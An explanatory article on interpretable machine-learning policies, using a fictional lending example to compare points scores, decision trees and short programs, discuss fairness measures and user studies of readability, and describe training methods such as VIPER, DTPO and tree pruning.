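# Interpretable policies: making learned decision rules readable to the people they affect

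## What a learned policy is and why people want to read it

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. A bank's lending policy, for example, maps each application to "approve" or "decline". A learned policy is one that a computer has fitted to past data or found by trial and error. In lending, a credit committee would once have written the rule. Banks, hospitals and public agencies now apply learned policies to people who did not help make them. Many of these policies are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, with so many adjustable numbers that nobody can trace a decision from start to finish.

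An interpretable policy has a form that its intended readers can follow, such as a table of points or a few lines of code. One proposal for making automated decisions accountable is to train policies in this form and publish the weights that show which goals take priority, for instance fairness over a high approval rate.

The law already requires some decisions to be explained. Lenders in the United States must tell a rejected applicant why. In Austria, a mobile phone operator turned away a customer after an automated check rated her credit too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that she had a right to an explanation that let her understand the decision and challenge it. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, because the explanation has to be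 concise and intelligible.

### One decision, and many in a row

The simplest kind of policy makes a single decision about each person. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) writes it as a function from a person's attributes to a decision, and uses the example of a bank that must decide on a loan before it knows whether the applicant will repay. Say the bank gains 1 on a repaid loan, loses 0.5 on a default and gets nothing from a refusal. If an applicant repays with probability *p*, approval earns the bank *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above one third. The most profitable policy is therefore to estimate *p* for each applicant and approve everyone above one third.

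Reinforcement learning deals with decisions that have consequences for later ones. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard vocabulary. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

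Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over everything that might happen.

In lending, the state is the applicant's attributes and the action is to approve or decline. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, set the reward for an approved loan at 1 − *c* if the borrower repays and −*c* if not, where *c* is the cost of lending; a refusal earns zero. Lending decisions need to be considered as a sequence because loans change people's finances. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models repayment and default as changing both the bank's profit and the attributes of the people who apply next. A policy trained this way may turn down a loan that looks profitable today because of how a default would affect later applications. This makes the policy harder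 to understand, because readers can see which action goes with which state, but the reason may lie several steps ahead.

### Three readable forms

A fictional loan applicant has a monthly income of €2,400, existing repayments of €840 (35% of income), a credit history of five years and one missed payment in the past year. The new loan would cost €150 a month. The three policies that follow are also fictional.

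A points score adds up a fixed number of points for each attribute. This one approves at 1 point or more:

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Credit history of four years or more | +2 |
| Monthly income above €2,000 | +1 |
| Repayments above 30% of income | −2 |
| Missed payment in the past year | −1 |

The total is 0, so the bank declines. A decision tree replaces the sum with a series of tests, where each answer determines the next test:

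```
missed payment in the past year?
   yes: repayments above 30% of income?
           yes: decline
           no:  approve
   no:  credit history of four years or more?
           yes: approve
           no:  decline
```

The applicant takes the "yes" branch twice and is out. Income on its own plays no part in this tree, and credit history plays none for anyone with a missed payment. A short program can also calculate quantities that are not on the application form:

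```
spare = income - repayments - 1200
spare = spare - 200 * missed_payments
if spare >= 1.5 * instalment: approve
else: decline
```

Here the spare amount is €160, below the required €225, so the bank declines again. The applicant can work out from any of the three forms what would have changed the decision. Existing repayments would have to fall to €720 under the score and the tree, but only to €775 under the program.

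Real policies are larger. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a points-based model on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. It sorts 23 attributes into ten groups, estimates default risk from each group and combines the ten estimates. Someone can check every step by hand, but it would take patience.

Reinforcement learning uses a different mix of forms. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly. Ten use decision trees, four use equations (the form closest to a points score) and three use programs. The largest group, with twenty works, uses methods that split a task into sub-tasks and learn a policy for each. Their inventors designed these methods to improve performance, not to make policies readable.

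### Reading the policy, or reading an explanation of it

A bank that wants to give reasons can also keep an opaque policy and use a second, simpler model to describe what it does. Most of the current debate about this practice goes back to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), she argued that decisions with serious consequences for people should come from models that are readable to begin with.

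The argument is that if an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, which the bank could use in place of the opaque one. So an explanation of a truly opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for a tenth of the people who receive it, and those people cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

Agreement on the outputs is also not enough to show how a policy works. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race was one of the terms, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that includes race can reproduce scores that COMPAS may well compute without it. This is a fair point about how the score is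 computed, but it doesn't show that the score is fair, since a formula that omits race can still harm one group more than another.

A similar problem occurs in lending. Chen and colleagues describe a credit agency that sends notices praising a customer for using little credit but also warning of too few open accounts. Both statements may accurately describe some part of the hidden calculation, but the customer still can't tell whether to borrow more or less.

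A simple model trained to imitate a complex one is an interpretable policy if it makes the decisions itself. If the complex model still makes them, the simple one is an explanation, with the problems just described. Saulières classifies 34 works on such imitations under "interpretable policy", so anyone judging a system has to check which model makes the decisions.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful attributes. She calls the supposed trade-off, which is the usual defence of opaque models, a "myth", and cites a list of three if-then rules, using age, sex and prior offences, that does about as well as COMPAS with its 130 or more inputs. On the home-equity data, Chen and colleagues' model effectively tied with XGBoost, a popular opaque method, and the best neural network. It was right 73.8% of the time, against 73.2%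 for XGBoost and 73.1% for the neural network.

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that where outcomes are noisy, as in loan repayment, so many different models fit the data about equally well that some are likely to be simple. She does not extend this argument to images and language, where the input almost completely determines the right answer and complex networks perform far better than simple models.

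The latest figures give less support to Rudin's argument about accuracy. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on 13 datasets by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four opaque models averaged 0.917, and a readable model that adds up one curve per attribute reached 0.900. They conclude that the evidence leans towards opaque models with explanations, but also that accuracy cannot settle a dispute about auditing and contesting decisions. That seems right. The difference of 0.017 is small, it may vanish on credit data, and a builder can measure it. For someone the bank turns down, Rudin's stronger argument is that the stated reasons should be the ones that produced the decision.

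### Three policies for one bank

Suppose a bank is choosing among three lending policies. Two thousand people apply, half from the north of a city and half from the south.

| Policy | Approval rate | Approved, north | Approved, south | Approval gap | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 710 | 530 | 18 points | 0.82 |
| B | 55% | 580 | 520 | 6 points | 0.94 |
| C | 48% | 485 | 475 | 1 point | 0.99 |

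The approval gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, |P(approve | north) − P(approve | south)|, and fairness here is one minus that gap. The gap doesn't show that 130 fewer northerners and 10 fewer southerners get loans under B than under A. If southerners made up less than about two fifths of applicants, B would approve a larger share of them than A does. But C approves a smaller share of southerners than B whatever the group sizes, as long as northerners still have the higher approval rate.

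There are older objections to the measure. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a bank can equalise approval rates by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. If the groups repay at different rates, a bank that predicted perfectly who would repay, and lent only to them, would fail the test. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) describes how equal approval rates can harm the disadvantaged group by leaving it with loans it cannot afford.

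Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity instead. Among people who would repay, the chance of approval should be the same in both groups:

P(approve | would repay, north) = P(approve | would repay, south).

Suppose 800 of the northern applicants and 600 of the southern ones would repay. Policy A might approve 680 and 510 of them, which is 85% in each group, and so satisfy equal opportunity despite an approval gap of 18 points. Policy C might approve 480 and 450, or 60% and 75%, and miss equal opportunity by 15 points despite an approval gap of 1 point. Other splits would also fit the approval counts, and the bank can't easily find out which is true, because it learns who repays only by lending. Valdrighi and colleagues show that checking equal opportunity on approved borrowers alone is worthless, because everyone in that sample got a loan and the two groups always come out equal. The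 approval gap is a cruder measure, but an outsider can check it because it requires only the decisions.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B would dominate a policy D that approved 52% with a gap of 9 points, because B approves more and has a smaller gap. None of A, B and C dominates another, so they form the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no available alternative dominates. The frontier depends on which measures are used, so D could join it if the bank also counted losses from default and D had the lowest.

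Wilms and Heitz prove that when the bank may use any rule and the measures are its own benefit and the approval gap, the rules on the frontier set a separate cut-off on the probability of repayment for each group. The law may forbid separate cut-offs, but a trained system with no access to group membership can approximate them using attributes that correlate with it. A policy may therefore treat the districts differently even if "district" does not appear in its points table.

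The frontier rules out D, but choosing among A, B and C requires priorities. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PASTEL, an algorithm that learns such priorities from people's choices between policies. In the paper's hypothetical example, a lender has a weight of 0.3 on approval rate and 0.8 on fairness, which represents a company that puts fairness first.

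### From reading to correction

Milani and colleagues suggest that an end user or decision maker could "audit, inspect, and reason about" weights like these. Rudin holds that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model. Carried through to the people whom the policy affects, the hope is a chain of five claims:

1. People can read the policy.
2. The reading shows the policy's priorities.
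3. Affected people, and not only its designers, can do the reading.
4. Having read it, they find faults.
5. Somebody corrects the faults.

Each link needs its own evidence because it can fail even when the earlier ones hold. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time.

The points table for the €2,400 applicant is as readable as a policy gets, but it does not show an approval gap. The size of the gap depends on who applies, so the same table could produce 18 percentage points in one city and 2 in another. Specialists at the credit-scoring company FICO evaluated Chen and colleagues' model and gave it an award, which is good evidence that specialists can read it but no evidence that a rejected applicant could. Rudin's remark on detecting bias is plausible, but she cites no test of it with readers.

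Correcting an error depends on someone having both the power and a motive to act. Rudin notes that a prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

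## Deciding who must read the policy and testing whether they can

Whether people can read a policy depends on who they are and what they need from it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the word covered several different ideas. Lipton advised defining the term before claiming that a model is interpretable. For a policy that decides about people, a usable definition specifies who will read the policy and what they need to do with it.

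### Readers and their tasks

Four parties might read a lending policy. The operator is the bank that runs it. A caseworker handles individual applications and talks to the applicants. An auditor, perhaps from a regulator, examines the policy as a whole. The affected person is the applicant. The examples in the table use the points score from the previous section, where the applicant with a monthly income of €2,400 scored 0 and was declined the loan.

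| Reader | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Predict what the policy will do, and check its priorities | How many more people would we decline if the threshold rose from 1 point to 2? |
| Caseworker | Predict one decision and give the reason for it | Does this file really come to 0 points? |
| Auditor | See the priorities and spot faults in the whole policy | Does the rule on repayments turn away more people in the south? |
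| Affected person | Find the reason for one decision, and any mistake in it | What would get me the loan? Did I really miss a payment? |

One document is unlikely to serve all four. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that someone looking for bias needs to know the patterns in the whole policy, while a rejected applicant needs the reasons for a single decision. They also expect readers' needs to vary with how much time they have and what they already know. A specialist may even prefer the larger of two models if it confirms familiar facts.

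Lipton argues that a useful explanation consists of statements that could turn out to be false, together with some way to challenge them and get the decision changed. An applicant trying to overturn a decision can check "Your repayments are above 30% of your income" against a bank statement, but can't check "Your profile does not meet our criteria." An applicant who objects to the 30% rule itself has taken on the auditor's task and needs to know who else the rule turns away.

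### Three senses of "interpretable"

Lipton separates three properties that people have in mind when they call a model transparent.

A model is simulatable if a person, given the input and the model, can work through every calculation behind the output in a reasonable time. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but each applicant's decision uses only ten of them. An applicant could retrace a decision in a couple of minutes, while an auditor would have to read all 1,023 tests. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for each decision. On this view, no type of model is inherently readable, and a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

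Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear score is hard to explain this way when its inputs are engineered features, which a specialist has constructed from the raw data. Suppose a bank divides a person's repayments by the median for customers with similar spending, takes the logarithm and multiplies it by −1.4. Anyone with a calculator can work out the score, but few applicants could say what this term means or what to do about it. Plain attributes are easier to understand, but their coefficients can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a model may associate vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

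Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee. A model can be transparent in this sense even if nobody can read it, such as a linear score with 5,000 attributes. This kind of transparency is of little use to an applicant, but it matters to an auditor who wants to retrain the policy and check that the result matches the one the bank is using.

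*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2019 survey, treats the three properties as nested, so that simulatable models are always decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The engineered score seems to be a counterexample, since people can do the sum without understanding its terms. A defender of the nested view could answer that simulating a model means thinking about it as a whole, which takes more than arithmetic. Anyone designing a test has to settle this, because asking readers for the output only checks their arithmetic. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), participants picked a formula's output from several options and answered questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves within a range. The share of correct answers to each kind of question measured a separate property.

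### Three levels of evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Rejected applicants might use the policy to decide whether to appeal, and researchers would compare them with applicants given an explanation written by a human expert. This kind of evaluation provides the strongest evidence but costs the most. The results can also be hard to interpret, because an appeal's success depends on the bank's staff as well as on the form of the policy.

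A human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the output for a given input (forward simulation), or say what change to the input would alter the output (counterfactual simulation). The €2,400 applicant who works out that repayments must fall to €720 is doing counterfactual simulation. Results from paid participants working on invented cases may not carry over to someone who has just been refused a loan.

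A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure some property of the model, such as the depth of a tree, and use it as a stand-in for readability. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model. Without such experiments, counting parts can't establish whether an applicant would understand the engineered score better than the thousand-leaf tree, even though the score has far fewer parts. Researchers still rely on such counts. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. That is a sensible convention for comparing algorithms, but it isn't evidence that any particular reader can follow the trees.

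### What people managed to follow

Most tests of whether people can follow a reinforcement-learning policy use games or simulated driving. The largest of the four studies described here, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), recruited 231 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants watched a simulated car on a motorway and predicted its next actions in four short clips, choosing from five options each time. They then received the car's policy in one of four formats and made four more predictions. The formats were a decision tree, a written description, a simplified and indented version of that description, and a program of if-else statements.

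Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, which the researchers converted to a number *c* between 0.2 and 1. With δ = +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the score was

score = Σ*c*δ (with the policy) − Σ*c*δ (without it).

Someone who first gave two right and two wrong answers, all at confidence 0.6, would score zero. If they then got three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, their score would be (3 × 0.8) − 0.4 = 2. Confident mistakes lower the score more than hesitant ones.

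Readers of the tree did best overall. They answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than readers of the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than readers of the ordinary text, according to the regression estimates. But among people with little computer science experience, readers of the simplified text scored higher than readers of the tree or the program. This subgroup result needs to be replicated, but it matters more to a lender than the average does, because most loan applicants aren't programmers.

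People's opinions of a format were a poor guide to how well they understood it. Participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, although they generally predicted worse with it. Those who first watched the car reach the finish had a better attitude towards the explanation than those who first watched it crash under the same policy, but they were no better at predicting. A bank that chose a format by customer satisfaction could easily choose one that its customers understand less well.

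Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, set a more mechanical task, asking 34 people with an average age of 25 to calculate a driving policy's output by hand. Each participant did three calculations with a tree that had short formulas at its leaves, three with a paragraph stating the same rules, and three with a neural network. Every calculation had two outputs, acceleration and lane changing. Participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were much faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable.

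Neural networks are hard to calculate by hand, so the comparison between the tree and the paragraph is more informative. Paleja and colleagues found no significant difference between these two in accuracy, time or ratings, but they split 34 people between two driving tasks and could have missed a modest difference. Their paragraph followed the tree branch by branch, whereas the larger study, by Tambwekar and colleagues, used descriptions that crowd workers had written freely. How carefully someone writes the text may matter as much as the choice between text and diagram.

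Participants in the driving study did not improve with practice. They were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, perhaps because they got tired or because the early questions were easier. Seeing a picture of the traffic didn't help either, and accuracy was slightly lower with the picture.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which nineteen machine-learning practitioners compared policies for the video game Pong from four methods. They rated how well they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it acted for the right reasons. The researchers' own method, INTERPRETER, which produces short Python programs, came first on all three. These ratings are opinions, and the practitioners did not have to predict any moves. The researchers could have tested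 the last rating directly by asking the practitioners to find an error in the INTERPRETER program for Pong, where one of the six tests uses the opponent's position instead of the ball's. The researchers describe the study as limited and want to include people from outside machine learning.

The newest of the four studies appears in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026). Fifty participants received a decision tree for the game MsPacman and answered four questions about which action it would choose. The researchers recorded answers and response times, and asked for a trust rating from 1 to 5. They present the results as charts and conclude that their policies preserve "human comprehensibility and trust". The design can't support much of this, because every participant saw the same tree and there was no group without it. Even perfect answers would not show that this form of policy is easier to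 follow than another. The published tree is also cut to three levels for legibility, but the game performance results come from the full tree.

Another problem is that the tree's inputs are sixteen numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these have no explicit meaning. A participant can follow "feature 13 above 0.81, feature 7 at most 1.97, feature 11 at most 20.08" to action 7 without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. This is the same problem as with the engineered score, but in a real experiment. The printed questions also don't seem to match the printed tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the tree starts by testing feature 13 against 0.81.

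People can also learn about a policy without reading its rules. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets users search for video clips of a policy in action, such as clips in which a car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. Laypeople could understand and write such queries. The harder task of finding faults was given to people with some knowledge of AI, who did better with the system than with a fixed selection of clips. An auditor could use a similar system to look up unusual loan decisions, but the study does not show that loan applicants could find faults this way.

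### Replacing readers with measurements

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and a builder may have thousands of candidate policies. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measurements that a computer can make instead. The time the policy takes to produce one action is a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and its size in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. These correspond to the two versions of simulatability that the thousand-leaf tree shows to be different.

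Raw timings are misleading because they depend on the software. In the 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues, trees took 79 microseconds per decision as Python programs and 236 as objects in a standard software library, a threefold difference unrelated to how easily people can read them. The newer method therefore "unfolds" every policy into plain Python, with each operation written out in sequence. A linear policy with three possible actions becomes three lines of arithmetic, followed by comparisons to find the largest result.

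The researchers produced roughly 40,000 policies by training simple models to imitate neural networks, then compared the types of policy by time and by size. Trees were more readable than neural networks when judged by time, but networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. The ranking by time agrees with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. This agreement supports using the measurements to discard hopeless candidates, but it covers only a broad ordering, and the researchers did not test any new readers.

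The measurements don't capture meaning or layout. If someone replaced `missed_payments` with `x4` in the short lending program from the previous section, the program would run at the same speed and take up fewer bytes, so its size score would improve even though it had become harder to understand. The tree and the if-else program in the study by Tambwekar and colleagues express the same logic and would unfold into much the same Python, but participants found the program harder to use because of its layout. A single number per policy also can't reflect a ranking that reverses with the reader's background, as it did in that study.

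### A test for a lending policy

A bank could use an experiment like this one to test whether its applicants can read its policy. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Recruit people who have applied for loans, including some whom a bank turned down. Record their education and their experience with computers, and report the results for each group as well as the average.

2. Choose twenty held-out cases, meaning applications that do not appear in the instructions, and ask what the policy will decide. Half should be approvals. Under policy A, which approves 62% of applicants, a person who always answered "approve" would get 62% right on a random sample, but only 50% on a balanced one. Some cases should lie close to the threshold, and in some the decision should be surprising, because common sense will give away the rest. Add a few questions about what would change a decision and what each attribute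 means, and score them separately.

3. Set the pass mark in advance. Sixteen out of twenty is reasonable, since someone guessing would reach it less than 1% of the time. With only four questions and two possible answers, one guesser in sixteen would get everything right. The bank also has to decide what share of readers must pass, for instance 80%.

4. Assign people at random to a group that sees the policy or a control group that sees the same applications without it. Most people have some idea of what lenders look for, so the control group will probably beat chance, and the policy deserves credit only for the difference. Testing the same people before and after they see the policy is cheaper, but practice could exaggerate the gain and tiredness could hide it.

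The bank would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. None of the four studies had that many for a single format. If the budget allows, a further group should receive an explanation written by an experienced loan officer, because a readable policy may help an applicant less than a good letter.

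## Training a policy in a readable form and counting the cost in performance

A bank can train a readable policy in two ways. In direct training, a computer searches among readable policies for the one that performs best. In distillation, it first trains a complex policy without requiring it to be readable, then trains a readable one to imitate it. Direct training is the natural choice for a single lending decision, because banks have years of records showing who repaid. Distillation is attractive for sequences of decisions, because standard reinforcement learning methods work on neural networks but not on decision trees.

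### Training a score or a tree directly

Chen and colleagues trained their home-equity model directly. The computer first looks for useful thresholds in each attribute. It tries different cut-offs, keeps the one that best separates people who defaulted from people who repaid, and repeats the search within the resulting groups. Each threshold becomes a yes-or-no question with its own coefficient. Training sets the coefficients by logistic regression, which adds a constant to the coefficients of all the "yes" answers and turns the total *z* into a probability:

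P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

One attribute is an external risk estimate, where a higher number means a safer borrower. The model adds 0.782 points of risk if the estimate is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. Everyone who has an estimate also gets −1.094. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds and gets 1.799 points from this attribute. An applicant at 73 gets 0.269, and one at 85 gets −1.094.

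Training keeps all four threshold coefficients at zero or above, so a higher estimate can never raise the predicted risk. Without this constraint, a model might treat a longer credit history as a bigger risk, which a bank would struggle to explain to an applicant. The constrained models did at least as well as an ordinary logistic regression on the same yes-or-no questions.

The model then combines the risk estimates from its ten groups of attributes in a second logistic regression. A version without groups, which adds up all the points, had an AUC of 0.805, against 0.806 for the full model. The grouping is therefore worth keeping only if it helps readers. A builder who wants a shorter table can penalise the sum of the absolute coefficients during training, which sets many of them to zero, and then round the rest to whole points. Rounding changes the policy, so the rounded score needs its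 own test.

Trees are harder to train by small adjustments, which is how neural networks learn. A slight change to a threshold in a tree usually alters no decision at all, and then a further change suddenly sends a whole group of cases down another branch. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with an algorithm called DTPO, which fits a new tree in every round:

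1. Start with a tree that has a single leaf and gives every action the same probability.
2. Run this policy for 10,000 steps. For each action taken, estimate how much better or worse it turned out than the average for that state. A neural network supplies the averages, but it is not part of the final policy.
3. Set new target probabilities, higher for actions that turned out well and lower for those that turned out badly.
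4. Fit a new tree to these targets. Keep it if it improves the training objective, and otherwise keep the old one.
5. Repeat, up to 1,500 times. In every tenth round, test a copy that always takes the most probable action. At the end, return the best of these copies.

Each new tree replaces the old one completely, so each batch of experience has to cover every situation that matters. Otherwise, the new tree will lack rules the old one had.

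### Distilling an expert policy

Distillation turns the task into ordinary prediction. The input is a state, and the right answer is whatever the complex policy, known as the teacher, does in that state. The obvious method is to record the teacher's decisions and fit a tree, the student, to them. But the student's mistakes lead to states that the recording doesn't contain. For example, a lending policy that approves slightly too many loans will eventually face more applicants with a default on file than its teacher did.

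Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with a loop called VIPER:

1. Run the teacher and record the states it reaches and the action it takes in each.
2. Calculate how much a mistake could cost in each recorded state.
3. Draw a new sample from the recorded states, in which the costly ones appear more often, and fit a tree to it.
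4. Run the tree. Label each state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there, and add these examples to the data.
5. Go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, return the tree that did best in testing.

An older method, DAgger, already used the teacher to label the states that the student reaches. VIPER adds the weighting by cost. The importance of a state *s* is

importance(*s*) = V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*),

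where V(*s*) is the expected return if the teacher makes all decisions from *s* onwards, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if the first action is *a* and the teacher takes over afterwards. The minimum is over all available actions, so the difference is the price of the worst one.

The bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 0.5 on a default, so approving an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 on average. Refusal is worth 0, so the importance is 0.85. For an applicant with a 35% chance, approval is worth only 0.025. The first applicant counts 34 times as much in the training sample as the second, so the tree's few branches go mainly to cases where an error is expensive. If the bank ignores the effect of loans on later applications, this weighting is the useful part of VIPER. Step 4 adds little because the student's decisions don't change who applies.

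In longer sequences, the student that disagrees least often with the teacher can be the wrong one to pick. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one student differs from the teacher only at the decisive step and earns nothing, while another takes a different route, disagrees much more often and earns almost the full reward. They also prove a guarantee for this kind of weighting. Over *T* steps, DAgger's guaranteed limit on lost reward can grow with *T*², but the new limit grows only with *T* if the student is accurate in the states where mistakes lose the most reward. The proof doesn't strictly cover trees, because the usual tree-fitting algorithm lacks a mathematical property the proof requires. In practice, VIPER's trees were about a tenth of the size of DAgger's.

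A recent result from Qian and colleagues shows the same problem with counting disagreements. They distilled a neural network that lands a simulated spacecraft into a tree and a logistic regression. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while the logistic regression agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4%. Both were fitted to a recording of the network's behavior, without VIPER's loop, which may partly explain why the tree did badly. Kohler and colleagues found that such one-off copying did worse than DAgger on both simple control tasks and simulated robots. A builder should therefore judge a distilled policy by the reward it earns when it makes the decisions itself, and use the rate of agreement to find the states where it goes wrong.

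Distillation also depends on a good teacher. In one of Vos and Verwer's 17 test tasks, a tiger has to catch an antelope on a small grid. The teacher scored 0.19 out of 1, the VIPER tree 0.27 and the DTPO tree 1.00. In a maze with slippery ice, where the teacher was good, VIPER scored 0.62 and DTPO 0.15. Averaged over tasks, the two methods scored about the same.

A small tree trained to imitate an excellent expert may still perform poorly. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that this happens when the tree can't approximate the expert well. A different small tree might have done better, but imitation won't find it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an earlier paper by Vos and Verwer, likewise reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best available balance between size and performance. If the budget allows, it is worth trying both imitation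 and direct optimization of the tree.

### Choosing the form, the attributes and the size

On the home-equity data, a single decision tree reached an AUC of 0.771 and the additive score reached 0.806. The score probably did better because it can use all 23 attributes for every applicant, while a short tree tests only a few. The order can be different in games. Kohler and colleagues compared trees, trees that test combinations of inputs, linear policies and small neural networks, and found that none was best in every task. Ordinary trees tended to earn the most reward in Atari games, and small networks in simple control tasks.

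The readable form also has to suit the actions. Qian and colleagues tried linear regression on the game RoadRunner, treating the numbers that label its 18 actions as quantities, and the score fell to almost nothing. A bank would make the same mistake if it coded "approve" as 1, "refer to an officer" as 2 and "decline" as 3. An applicant with equally strong reasons for approval and refusal would be referred to an officer, whether or not the officer could add anything.

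The choice of attributes can matter more than the choice between a readable and an opaque model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the original numbers with yes-or-no questions, the AUC rose from 0.771 to 0.801 for logistic regression and from 0.782 to 0.800 for XGBoost, the opaque method. Most of the opaque model's apparent advantage came from its ability to handle thresholds, which a readable model can also use.

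Some attributes improve prediction but are hard for readers to understand. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from systems that warn police departments about officers at risk of misconduct. A commander can understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years", but not "positive first principal component of arrest data", which is a mathematical blend of many columns. The builder can train the policy with and without such an attribute and compare performance. Plain attributes also make errors easier to find. If the training data include the later outcome of an investigation, the model can appear to predict an outcome that was already in its data. Someone who sees the case's status listed as a main reason for the prediction can catch this error.

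The simplest way to choose a tree's size is to train trees with 4, 8, 16 and more leaves and plot the reward against the number of leaves. Vos and Verwer found that four leaves were enough to balance a pole on a cart, eight to cross a small icy maze and 16 to keep a pendulum upright. Swinging the pole up from hanging and then balancing it took 64 to 128 leaves. They could explain every path of a small tree for the balancing task in words. A 29-node tree for the swing-up task may have been too large to interpret completely, though they could still see that its left and right sides mirrored each other.

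Bastani and colleagues' trees had up to 1,000 nodes, far too many for people to follow, but they were built mainly so that software could verify the policy. In a simplified version of Pong, the software found a case where the tree would miss the ball. After lengthening the paddle slightly, the researchers could prove that the tree never loses. An auditor may therefore be able to use a tree that is too large for applicants to read.

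### Pruning a tree that has grown too large

A builder can also start with a large tree and cut it back. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, began with distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compared three ways of pruning them. The first removes everything below a chosen depth. The second removes the splits below a node if nearly all the training cases there have the same action. The third runs the policy, counts how often it passes through each node, removes the least-used nodes and runs the policy again to check whether the reward has dropped. After every cut, the software also merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing any decision.

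The third method did best on most tasks. It needs a safeguard because a rarely used node may be crucial, such as one that prevents a crash. The builder therefore limits how much performance the tree can lose in each cut and sets an absolute floor. Suppose the original tree earns 200, the limit is 10 per cut, and the floor is 160. A tree that earns 185 must still earn at least 175 after the next cut, while one that earns 165 must still earn at least 160. When a cut breaks either limit, the algorithm splits the batch of nodes in half and tries each half separately.

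This safeguard isn't enough for a lending policy. A branch that applies to one applicant in 200 barely affects total profit, so the algorithm may remove the branch even if it treats those applicants correctly. The bank should check whose decisions changed when each branch was removed.

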